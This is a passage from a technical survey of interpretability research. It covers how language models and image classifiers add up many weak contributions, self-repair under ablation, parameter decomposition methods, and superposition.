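If we treat the final rescaling of the residual stream as fixed, each component adds its own amount to the score of every possible next token. An attention head's output is in turn a sum over the words it draws on. Chughtai and colleagues could therefore work out how much each head added to "Italy", and how much of that came from the subject ("The Colosseum") or the relation ("is in the country of"). They found four mechanisms:

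- Subject heads draw on the subject and raise whatever goes with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads draw on the relation and raise many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- MLP blocks raise many countries at once and don't favour the right one.

Subject heads contributed 18 percent of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP blocks 30 percent. These shares exclude several components that lowered the score.

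The paper illustrates this kind of sum with a toy network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12 and −0.5 for 9, so the network gets both right, although neither part tests for divisibility by 6. In the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" is like 12 because it fits both the subject and the relation, while "Rome" fits only the subject and "Spain" only the relation.

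Chughtai and colleagues then removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the scores and measured the loss. The table converts the losses for three relations into typical probabilities of the right answer.

| Contribution removed | Country of a landmark | Sport of an athlete | Main nutrient of a food |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 51% | 20% |
| Subject heads | 17% | 45% | 1% |
| Relation heads | 2% | 9% | 17% |
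| Mixed heads | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| MLP blocks | 21% | 2% | 1% |

For landmarks, removing any one of the four mechanisms does serious damage, which would not happen if one of them dominated. The mix varies between relations, though: subject heads hardly matter for sports, and relation heads hardly matter for nutrients. Deleting contributions is normally a weaker test than reversing them, but here deletion is often enough to change the model's answer. When the right answer's probability falls to 2 percent, some other word has almost certainly overtaken it.

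Which contribution looks decisive also depends on which alternative the answer is compared with. The relation heads raise "Italy" and "Spain" by similar amounts, so the lead of "Italy" over "Spain" has to come from the subject. Its lead over "Rome" has to come from the relation, because the subject heads raise both. A researcher who measured only the lead over "Spain" could conclude that the subject alone determines the answer.

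The four mechanisms may be less independent in larger models. Chughtai and colleagues found similar types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but in Pythia-6.9b the relation heads often favoured the right answer too. Earlier layers had copied information about the athlete onto the word "sport", where one of these heads read it. When they blocked that copying, the head raised much the same sports for every athlete. Contributions that look like separate evidence can therefore come from the same word.

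Chughtai and colleagues suspect that models use sums like this because several shallow computations are easier to learn than one deep one. Small amounts of support for wrong answers also do little harm, as long as the right answer scores much higher.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B and three other models do arithmetic using a large collection of partial rules instead of an exact procedure like the one children learn at school. Llama 3 treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to answer 226 − 68 by producing "158" in a single step rather than digit by digit. Models that split numbers into digits might do arithmetic differently.

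Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching on 100 problems that the model answered correctly for each of the four basic arithmetic operations. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the model then raise the answer's score. A circuit of these parts had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Keeping 200 neurons in each of the 16 later MLP blocks, and fixing the blocks' other neurons at their averages, was enough to produce correct answers. That is 3,200 neurons per operation, or about 0.7 percent of the model's total. About 45 percent of the neurons important for any one operation were not important for the other three.

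Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such rule. It counted a match when the problems that activated a neuron most overlapped enough with those the rule predicts. The researchers chose the possible rules by looking at neurons, so the rules may partly reflect what people find easy to recognise.

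Rough rules can pick out an exact answer if enough of them overlap. Suppose three rules each add 1 to the score of every number that fits. The first covers numbers from 150 to 180, the second numbers ending in 8, and the third numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178 tied, but only 158 also fits the third, so it wins with 3 points. If any one rule were removed, 158 would tie with other numbers.

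The ablation results are consistent with this. When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems where that rule applied fell from 95 percent to about 66 percent on average. It did not fall further partly because other rules also supported the answer. Zeroing neurons from several rules that fitted the same problem reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9b, zeroing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage the researchers examined.

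The model's mistakes indicate that its answers depended on the strength of the rules' contributions, as in the weighted additive rule, and not on their number, as in tallying. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's score.

Nikankin and colleagues call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Unlike take-the-best, the model applies all its rules at once and adds up the results. The rest could outweigh the contribution of any single neuron or type of rule. The decision is therefore clearly compensatory by the reversal test, even though it depends on fewer than 1% of the neurons.

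### Many neurons, related concepts

The neurons that contribute to a fact could each represent something different, or they could all represent variations of the same thing. Shone and Dunlap studied this in open models including Llama 3.1 8B. They examined what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

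If a pattern in the residual stream meant "France" in layer 10 and something else in layer 20, the contributions of neurons in the two layers would not combine in a simple way. By moving neurons' outputs between layers, Shone and Dunlap found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so it is reasonable to treat contributions from different layers as terms in one sum.

They also found that the model reaches a fact by several paths, which explains why you usually have to change many neurons to make it get the fact wrong. Each of those neurons mostly adds related concepts, so its contribution is usually easy to describe, even when the fact depends on many neurons.

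Standard descriptions of neurons can miss this. For example, an automatic description of the neuron that promotes "John" covers when the neuron is active but doesn't mention John.

These facts had no single dominant neuron on the reversal test. The number of cues is harder to determine, because related neurons may all respond to the same word. Suppose a question about the author of the fourth Gospel activates 50 neurons connected with the Bible, the apostles and authorship, and all 50 depend on the word "Gospel". Ablating a few would not change the answer, but replacing "Gospel" could silence all 50. Ablating neurons can't distinguish this case from one in which 50 different words each supply some evidence. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to change the words and see which neurons respond together.

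### When other parts make up the loss

Ablation can also make contributions look smaller than they are. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. This surprised them because the models had been trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so encourages networks to develop backups.

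Researchers now call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = (change in the right token's score) − (change in the ablated part's direct effect)

The direct effect is the amount a part adds to the score by itself. If an attention head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. An experimenter who looked only at the final score would credit the head with less than half of what it normally contributes.

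In one study, researchers ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training data, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model made up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. The same happened in other model families. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token, though averaging hides much of this variation. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so that the model did better without a head that had been helping.

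Part of the repair comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream, which magnifies the rest of the stream when researchers remove a head that agreed with it. If the model divides by S before the ablation and by S′ afterwards, z is the original score and d is the head's direct effect, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1)z − (S/S′)d

assuming that the replacement adds nothing to the score. With z = 15, d = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 percent change in scale is enough to hide more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they describe this figure as a rough indication. No later component has to respond for this to happen.

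Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3, and the measured self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons can account for much of this effect. In Llama 7B, the most important neuron alone made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. The important neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of the tokens.

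Some heads also act as backups. In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences about John and Mary, three heads normally copy the right name to the output, and eight others take over some of the work if researchers ablate those three. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablation could identify the eight. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so chance is 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model scored 0.60. Ablating the three main heads first, then measuring how much more each remaining head mattered, scored 0.94. So a search that ablates one part at a time tends to miss backups and underestimate the parts they back up.

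The balance between these causes depends on how many heads researchers ablate. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the repair into reduced suppression of the answer by some heads, extra support from all other components, and rescaling. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, extra support supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair to the answer's lead. With twenty or more ablated, it contributed at least twice as much as reduced suppression. Self-repair is not only a side effect of ablation, since the study also found it in Pythia-410M when the weights of certain heads were deliberately rounded badly, which weakened those heads without switching them off.

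Rushing and Nanda suggest that backups exist because each layer improves on the result of earlier layers. In their account, when an earlier head copies a name, its output keeps later heads from copying it too. Ablating the earlier head removes this effect, so a later head with the same ability copies the name instead. They found some heads that become less active when their own output is fed back to them, which fits this idea. But the heads that continue repeated sequences do not seem to have backups, so the explanation does not cover every case.

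Circuit searches are still useful despite self-repair. The most important parts often have much larger effects than the rest, so they stand out even after partial repair, as Rushing and Nanda point out. But self-repair makes ablating one part at a time a poor way to show that weak contributions don't matter. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by ablating several parts together, or by removing only a part's direct contribution to the score and holding everything else fixed, as Chughtai and colleagues did for factual recall.

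### Why self-repair is different from weighing cues

Self-repair differs from a compensatory decision rule, though the two sound similar. Self-repair is a change in the parts' contributions after someone has damaged the network. Under a compensatory rule, cues offset one another because their contributions add up in the intact network, and no part has to change in response to another.

Self-repair and dependence on many cues can each occur without the other. Suppose a network closes a string by looking only at the opening quotation mark, and has a backup head for reading the mark. Ablating the main head would trigger self-repair, but the decision would still rest on one cue. A simple weighted sum can combine a thousand cues with no self-repair, because removing one term leaves the others unchanged.

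Neurons that counteract other parts of the network are harder to classify. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like repair is opposition already present in the intact model. On the John and Mary task, the seven heads that follow the paper's proposed law all counteract other parts in this way. The paper also cites Oskin's study of 18 models, where the total contribution against the predicted token was a median of seven times the total in its favour. The model can still predict that token because only its score relative to other tokens matters, and theirs may be even lower.

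Oskin's seven-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than it first appears that weak contributions oppose one another on a large scale, because a contribution and the one that offsets it may reflect a single cue. If a neuron always subtracts 70 percent of what a head adds, the two act as one cue with a reduced weight, and a reversal test should leave them together. The ratio does not separate such pairs from independent contrary cues, so we can't use it to estimate how often contrary evidence could have won.

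### Adding up an image

Researchers first studied similar questions about inputs in image classifiers. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, a family of networks that classify an image using many small, overlapping windows. For each window, a BagNet computes a score for every category without using the rest of the image. It then averages the scores over all the windows and picks the category with the highest average.

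The network can't detect whether a wheel is below a door, or whether the parts of a bird are in the right places. With windows of 33 by 33 pixels in images of 224 by 224, its top five predictions still included the right category 87.6 percent of the time, compared with about 93 percent for a standard ResNet-50. With windows of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5 percent, about the same as for AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012.

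BagNets are compensatory by construction, at least between windows. Many windows that slightly favour "cat" can together outweigh one that strongly favours "dog". But one local feature can still dominate the decision for an image in which only a few windows weakly favour another class.

The high accuracy shows that adding up weak local evidence is enough for much of the task, but ordinary networks might work differently. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking parts of images. In VGG-16, an older network, the damage from masking several distant parts together was close to the sum of the damage from masking each one alone. Deeper and more accurate networks fitted this pattern less well, so they probably relied more on relations between distant parts.

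### A few pixels, or the simplest feature

Other experiments on images seem to favour one-reason decisions. In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, Brandon Carter and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier confident. Their basic method repeatedly masks the pixels whose removal lowers confidence least, then keeps just enough of the last remaining pixels to hold confidence above a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos, networks stayed confident with 95 percent of the image masked. People could see nothing recognisable in the roughly 51 of 1,024 pixels that were left.

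This example shows that a few pixels can be enough to produce the answer, but masking deletes the other pixels, so it doesn't show whether they could have reversed it. As with learned masks, the search can also assemble a pattern that has little to do with how the network handles the whole image. Each of the 51 pixels may also still contribute only weakly.

Harshay Shah and colleagues (2020) ran a better test in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photo of a vehicle in the other. In training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the category. Then they shuffled one half at a time across the test images. The networks still classified nearly every image correctly from the digit when the photos were shuffled, but their accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than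 guessing, when the digits were shuffled.

Shuffling puts the two halves in conflict in about half of the images. In almost all of these, the network followed the digit, so the photo had almost no influence. This is the clearest example of a single dominant cue in this section, but it is artificial. The digit was a perfect guide in training and much easier to learn than the difference between a car and a truck, so training did little to encourage the network to use the photo. The digit is also made up of many pixels, and the network presumably had to add up evidence from them to recognise it.

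### What the words in a prompt contribute

These image studies are several years old and used small networks. In language models, researchers can trace contributions back to particular words. When recalling facts, these models look more like a BagNet than like the network that used only the digit, because no single word in the prompt determines the answer.

Chughtai and colleagues give an example from one mixed head in Pythia-2.8b, on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The part of the head's output that comes from the relation adds 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball", which alone would put "games" slightly ahead. The part from the name adds 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games". Together they put "basketball" ahead by 1.43 to 1.35, so the name changes the order even though the relation supplies most of the score.

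Some real prompts also contain the kind of conflict that Shah and colleagues had to create. If the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject heads still raise the score of "basketball", because they respond to the name whatever the question. Other contributions raise the scores of countries, so the model can still answer correctly. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" had the third-highest score, after "France" and "Belgium". "Paris" fits the subject closely and "Belgium" fits the relation, but only "France" has strong support from both the subject and the relation.

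Arithmetic also needs several parts of the input, because the result depends on both numbers and the operation. A neuron that responds only to whether the first number is even can narrow down the answer but can't select it. In both tasks, there are far more contributions inside the network than cues in the prompt. For example, thousands of neurons may help compute 226 − 68 from only two numbers and a minus sign.

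## How much of the parameter set matters on one input?

Counting the neurons that help with a subtraction doesn't show how many of each neuron's weights the subtraction uses. An active neuron in a large model has thousands of incoming weights, and many of them may make no difference on a particular input. These include weights that multiply an activation of zero and weights whose contributions cancel. If a neuron has weights of 3 and −3 on two inputs that happen to be equal, removing both weights changes nothing, but removing only one changes the neuron's activation. A researcher who tested weights one at a time would therefore conclude that both matter.

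### Splitting a matrix into parts

Parameter decomposition methods therefore look for patterns that run across many weights. They write the network's weights as a sum of such patterns, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. Here is a small example, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix:

(2 1; 1 2) = 1.5 × (1 1; 1 1) + 0.5 × (1 −1; −1 1)

| Input | First part's output | Second part's output | Whole matrix's output |
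|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (2, 1) |

On the input (1, 1), only the first part contributes to the output, although all four weights are nonzero and each is a sum of both parts. Pruning could not reveal this, because setting any of the weights to zero would change the output.

The number of parts an input uses depends on how we split the matrix. We could also split it by columns, into (2 0; 1 0) and (0 1; 0 2). Then (1, 1) needs both parts and (1, 0) needs only one. The first split uses fewer parts per input if the network only receives multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the second uses fewer if it only receives multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best way to divide the weights therefore depends on the data.

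### Removal in any combination

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. It has four main elements, which they train together:

1. Parts: each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple matrices and a remainder, W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ. Each simple matrix, or subcomponent, measures how far the input x lies along v and writes the vector u multiplied by that amount. The first part in the example reads along (1, 1) and writes (1.5, 1.5). A penalty keeps the remainder Δ small.
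2. Importance: a second network takes in the model's activations and gives every part a causal importance g at every token. A value of 0 means that the part is removable there, and a value of 1 means that it has to stay.
3. Pressure to use few parts: a penalty on the importances pushes as many as possible towards zero. A further penalty on frequently used parts makes it cheaper to split a part that serves two unrelated purposes.
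4. Removal: the method multiplies each part by g + (1 − g)r, where r lies between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Training penalises any resulting change in the model's output.

Some values of r are random, and an adversary chooses others by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible. If two parts cancel each other, both have to count as important, because the adversary could remove one and keep the other. A method that only removed all the unneeded parts together could classify both as unneeded. The adversarial search comes close to a reversal test, because the adversary can remove the weak contributions that favour an answer and keep those that oppose it.

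Two earlier methods used weaker tests. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which also looks for components that sum to the network's weights. On each input, it keeps the few components with the highest attribution scores. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method requires too much computation for anything but small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used simple matrices as components and learned how important each one was, but tested them only by removing components at random.

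Random removals can fall far short of the worst case. Suppose 500 unneeded parts each raise an answer's lead by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. Removing each part with a probability of one half typically shifts the lead by about 0.16, but an adversary that removes only the 500 parts that raise the lead shifts it by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, a later adversarial test could make the model's predictions worse than random ones.

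### 205 parts per token

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a large, varied collection of text. They divided the 28 million weights outside the embeddings into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were in use after training, and each token position required an average of 205, or 2.1 percent of those in use. Of the 205, 92 were in the last layer and only 19 in the second.

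Written out as vectors, 205 parts take up at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3 percent of the 28 million weights. One part can extend over every weight in its matrix, so the other 97 percent of the weights were not necessarily idle. Some of the reduction comes from redundancy across all inputs. The second layer's query matrix, which helps determine where attention goes, has 768 rows and columns and could need 768 parts, but only 15 were ever in use on any text.

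The next table gives the model's loss when different parts run. The last column gives the share of the original training run it took to reach the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

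Running only the important parts raises the loss by 8.5 percent, about three times the 2.9 percent that Tigges and colleagues allowed when they zeroed weak neurons. The parts that the method classifies as unneeded therefore matter a good deal in total. Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved the result in the last row by training for it directly, but they avoided this because a decomposition can do well on that measure without capturing how the model works.

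The adversary can do much more damage. The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160 steps. Spreading the probability evenly over all 50,277 possible tokens would give at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts changes the predictions more than replacing them with a uniform guess would.

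Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness. As in the example with 1,000 parts, parts that do no useful work on an input can still add a little noise, which normally cancels out. A sufficiently precise adversary can remove all the noise in one direction, and no decomposition with many such parts could withstand this. They therefore evaluated their method with an adversary that had to use the same removals for 128 texts at once, so that it had to exploit systematic faults rather than the noise in a single text. They think their method should be more robust than it is, but do not know how much robustness is enough. The destructive combinations show that weak contributions could overturn the model's predictions, but an ordinary text may never produce such a one-sided combination.

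### Six parts or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the parts behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues first required only that the selected parts predict "her" when everything else is off. Six parts were enough, and they formed two easily understood paths. One carries information about the princess's gender to the word "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. With only these six parts running, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

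An adversary that could switch the other parts back on in any combination reduced this probability to less than 0.0005. When the search included the adversary, it returned 150 parts instead of six, counting a part once for each word where it was needed. Even then, the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. The six parts favour "her" but do not suppress the paths that lead to other words, because a search that switches those paths off does not need the parts that suppress them.

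The choice between "her" and "his" is much simpler than the whole prediction. Removing only the part that writes the gender information in the last layer changed the full model's top answer to "his". For "The prince lost", the simple search again found six parts, and running those six on the princess sentence also gave "his". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it. If so, this choice may depend on a single cue, although the probability of "her" among all possible words depends on about 150 parts.

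In a second example of how the simple search can mislead, the model has to close an angle bracket a few tokens after it opened. In the full model, removing five parts from the second layer's attention output lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When the researchers switched off everything except the parts selected for this prediction, removing that layer's attention output left the probability at almost 1. They believe the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits, because most searches don't test removals in other combinations.

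### Editing one part

If a part does only one job, changing it should change only one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in the third layer that are active on the first character of text emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley face. They edited one of these parts so that its output strongly favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, with limited effects on other text.

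Bushnaq and colleagues compared this hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 10 examples caused less unwanted change than the hand edit in the words around emoticons, but more in the rest of the data. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures. The hand edit needed no training examples once the decomposition existed, but they acknowledge choosing a task that seemed to have its own small set of parts in the model.

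*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports a similar result for facts, using the earlier stochastic method. In GPT-2 small, removing at most two parts lowered the probability the model assigned to "golf" as Tiger Woods's sport and had little effect on unrelated examples. As with steering, other parts may still contribute to the behaviour.

### Did the training impose the sparsity?

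The method rewards low counts, so a low count is weak evidence by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that networks don't use all their mechanisms equally on every input, which is close to the claim at issue. The figure of 205 depends on how heavily they penalised importance, which they say is one of the most sensitive settings. If the penalty is too large, the output becomes inaccurate, and if it is too small, too many parts are active. The figure is therefore one point on a trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts.

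Without the removal test, a decomposition could look extremely sparse and explain nothing about how the network computes. For example, it could have a separate part for each training text that, run alone, reproduces the model's output on that text, plus one more part that makes the total equal the real weights. Each text would then need only one part, but the decomposition would just be a lookup table of the training data. The removal test rules this out because it requires that the parts for other texts can be left on, and their combined output would ruin the prediction.

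The number of parts in use is some evidence that the test works. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with between half and four times as many parts as in the main run, 6,500 to 7,000 were in use every time, by a slightly stricter definition of use. When they gave transcoders more features, the number in use rose almost in proportion, which suggests that the transcoders were splitting broad features into narrower ones. Despite the penalties, two parts that direct attention to recent tokens were important on 97 and 99.8 percent of tokens.

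The accuracy comparison is less one-sided. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate each MLP block separately, raised the loss more than parameter decomposition did for the same number of active units. Parameter decomposition lost this advantage when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders to match the model's final output. One such set raised the loss by 0.23, while parameter decomposition raised it by 0.42. But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations instead received the output of earlier transcoders, errors included, the loss rose by around 3. Parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions tested. Its parts seem closer to what the model computes, even if they aren't the most efficient way to reproduce its output.

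The parts differ considerably between training runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part to the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. They suspect the same network may have many equally good decompositions. The number of parts an input needs could be similar in all of them, but a list of 205 particular parts is not the only possible account of what the model did.

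Computations that run all the time are another difficulty. In the discussion under *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced the work, one respondent concedes that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. The method separates mechanisms by differences in when they matter, so it is best at finding the kind of sparsity it assumes. A useful control would be to run it on a network known to need most of its mechanisms on every input. It should return a high count or a large error. If it returned a low count with a small error, the figure of 205 would mean little.

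### Small changes instead of removals

Another approach measures how small changes in the weights would affect the output, without removing anything. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) starts from the observation that many changes to a large model's weights hardly affect its loss. Even more changes should be harmless if the output has to stay the same on only some of the inputs.

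For each input, the method picks another input at random and measures how much the model's two outputs differ. It then calculates how this difference would respond to a small change in each weight, which gives one long gradient vector per input. From these gradients, the method learns a set of directions in weight space such that each gradient can be approximately reconstructed from a few of them. Each direction represents a possible mechanism.

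In a toy network that compresses five features into two hidden units, the method found one direction for each feature, with a reconstruction error of 19 percent. Changing the weights along one direction mainly affected the outputs for inputs with the matching feature. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference when several features are active together. The error was smaller in a larger toy network.

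This is weaker evidence of sparse computation than a successful removal. A gradient describes the effect of small changes near the current weights, but switching off a mechanism can be a large change. Chrisman and colleagues completely turned off a computation in the simplest toy network, but note that this is harder in models where the effect of a change varies more with its size. They also choose in advance what share of the directions the method can use for each batch of inputs, so that share is not a finding about the network.

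### From 67 million parameters to billions

The developers of adversarial decomposition said in their announcement that it was more or less ready for models people care about. Five months later, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reported poor results from applying it to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They gave a language model four texts on which one of the method's parts was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The language model was right 37 percent of the time for parts from GPT-2 small, 20 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 22 percent for Qwen3-8B. Removing parts to change a chosen feature was no more precise than removing random ones.

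Poor tuning may explain some of this failure. Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues warn that it usually needs adjusting for each model. Cao and colleagues also found that the penalty was often too weak or too strong. They had a competing method to promote, which scored 57 to 68 percent on the same test. Still, their results are the most direct evidence so far about larger models, and they don't support the idea that the 2.1 percent figure would carry over.

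The competing method also does not show how many parts of the weights a prediction needs. Cao and colleagues divided the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model into meaningful parts, but they fixed the average number of active parts at 32 per matrix before training. Their method uses one set of features both to describe the model's activations and to switch the parts on and off, and it is trained on the output of each matrix rather than on the model's final predictions. This makes the parts easier to interpret. They left out the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because adding it had mixed or harmful effects on their results.

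The amount of computation required is also an obstacle. Based on its published dimensions, the network that assigned importances in the four-layer model had about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it was analysing. It was trained on 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model was. If computation is proportional to weights multiplied by tokens, training the importance network took about twice as much computation as training the original model, not counting the computation used by the adversary.

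In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey also say that scaling up would take vast amounts of computation. They instead look only for the parts that process chosen inputs, and leave everything else in one large catch-all component. In small language models, this method recovered circuits that were reproducible and faithful to the original. It could make it practical to count the parts behind particular decisions in a large model, but not to work out what share of the model's parts they make up, because the catch-all component remains undivided.

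## How can dense weights hold computations that are rarely used?

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model with dense weight matrices into parts, and found that processing an average token required about 2 percent of the parts the model ever used. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, could explain this. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. Superposition works only if few features are active at once, so it would account for both the dense weights and the sparse use. Researchers disagree about whether large trained models rely on it.

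### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct them with ReLU. When the features were usually all active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

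If we call the corners A to E in order, we can work out the reading along each direction when some features are active at strength 1.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The unwanted readings are called interference. When only A is active, the network can remove them by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU, which leaves only A, reduced to 0.69. When A and C are both active, B has the highest reading even though it is absent, so no threshold can remove B and keep A and C. The pentagon is therefore useful only if such pairs are rare.

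### Interference in 1,000 dimensions

A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. Two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by 1/√1000, or about 0.03, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. If k other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps partly cancel, and the typical noise in a reading is

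noise ≈ √(k / 1000)

With 20 active features, this is about 0.14, compared with a signal of 1. With 1,000 active features, it is about 1, so the signal is lost.

The typical noise does not depend on how many features the layer stores, but the worst noise does. If a layer stores a million features in random directions and 20 are active, the highest reading among the absent features will be about 0.7. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is needed to rule out such errors. If each feature is read with one fixed weighted sum, and that sum has to be accurate for every combination of k active features, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of k.

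*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) sums up the conditions as a chain of inequalities: there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features.

### From storing to computing

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that receives a set of features, each either 0 or 1, and has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only if both features are 1. One neuron can compute the AND of one pair as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but using a separate neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

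Their construction needs far fewer neurons when m is large. Each neuron reads a random selection of the features and activates if at least two are on. The average of the neurons that read two particular features indicates whether both are on. Other features also activate some of these neurons, but this is uncommon if few features are on, and averaging reduces the resulting error.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of active features and a permitted error of ε, about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons are enough if each of the m features arrives on its own input. If the features arrive in superposition, the number is about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. These results are about very large m. Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. Allowing an error of 0.1 multiplies that by 100, to about 2.5 trillion. If the unstated constant is around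 1, this would be more neurons than the 500 billion pairs of features.

Errors build up when such layers are stacked, so Hänni and colleagues alternate them with layers that correct the errors. They consider logical circuits in which few gates are active in any layer. They argue, partly with a proof sketch, that a deep network with d neurons per layer can then imitate such a circuit with about d¹·⁵ gates per layer, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

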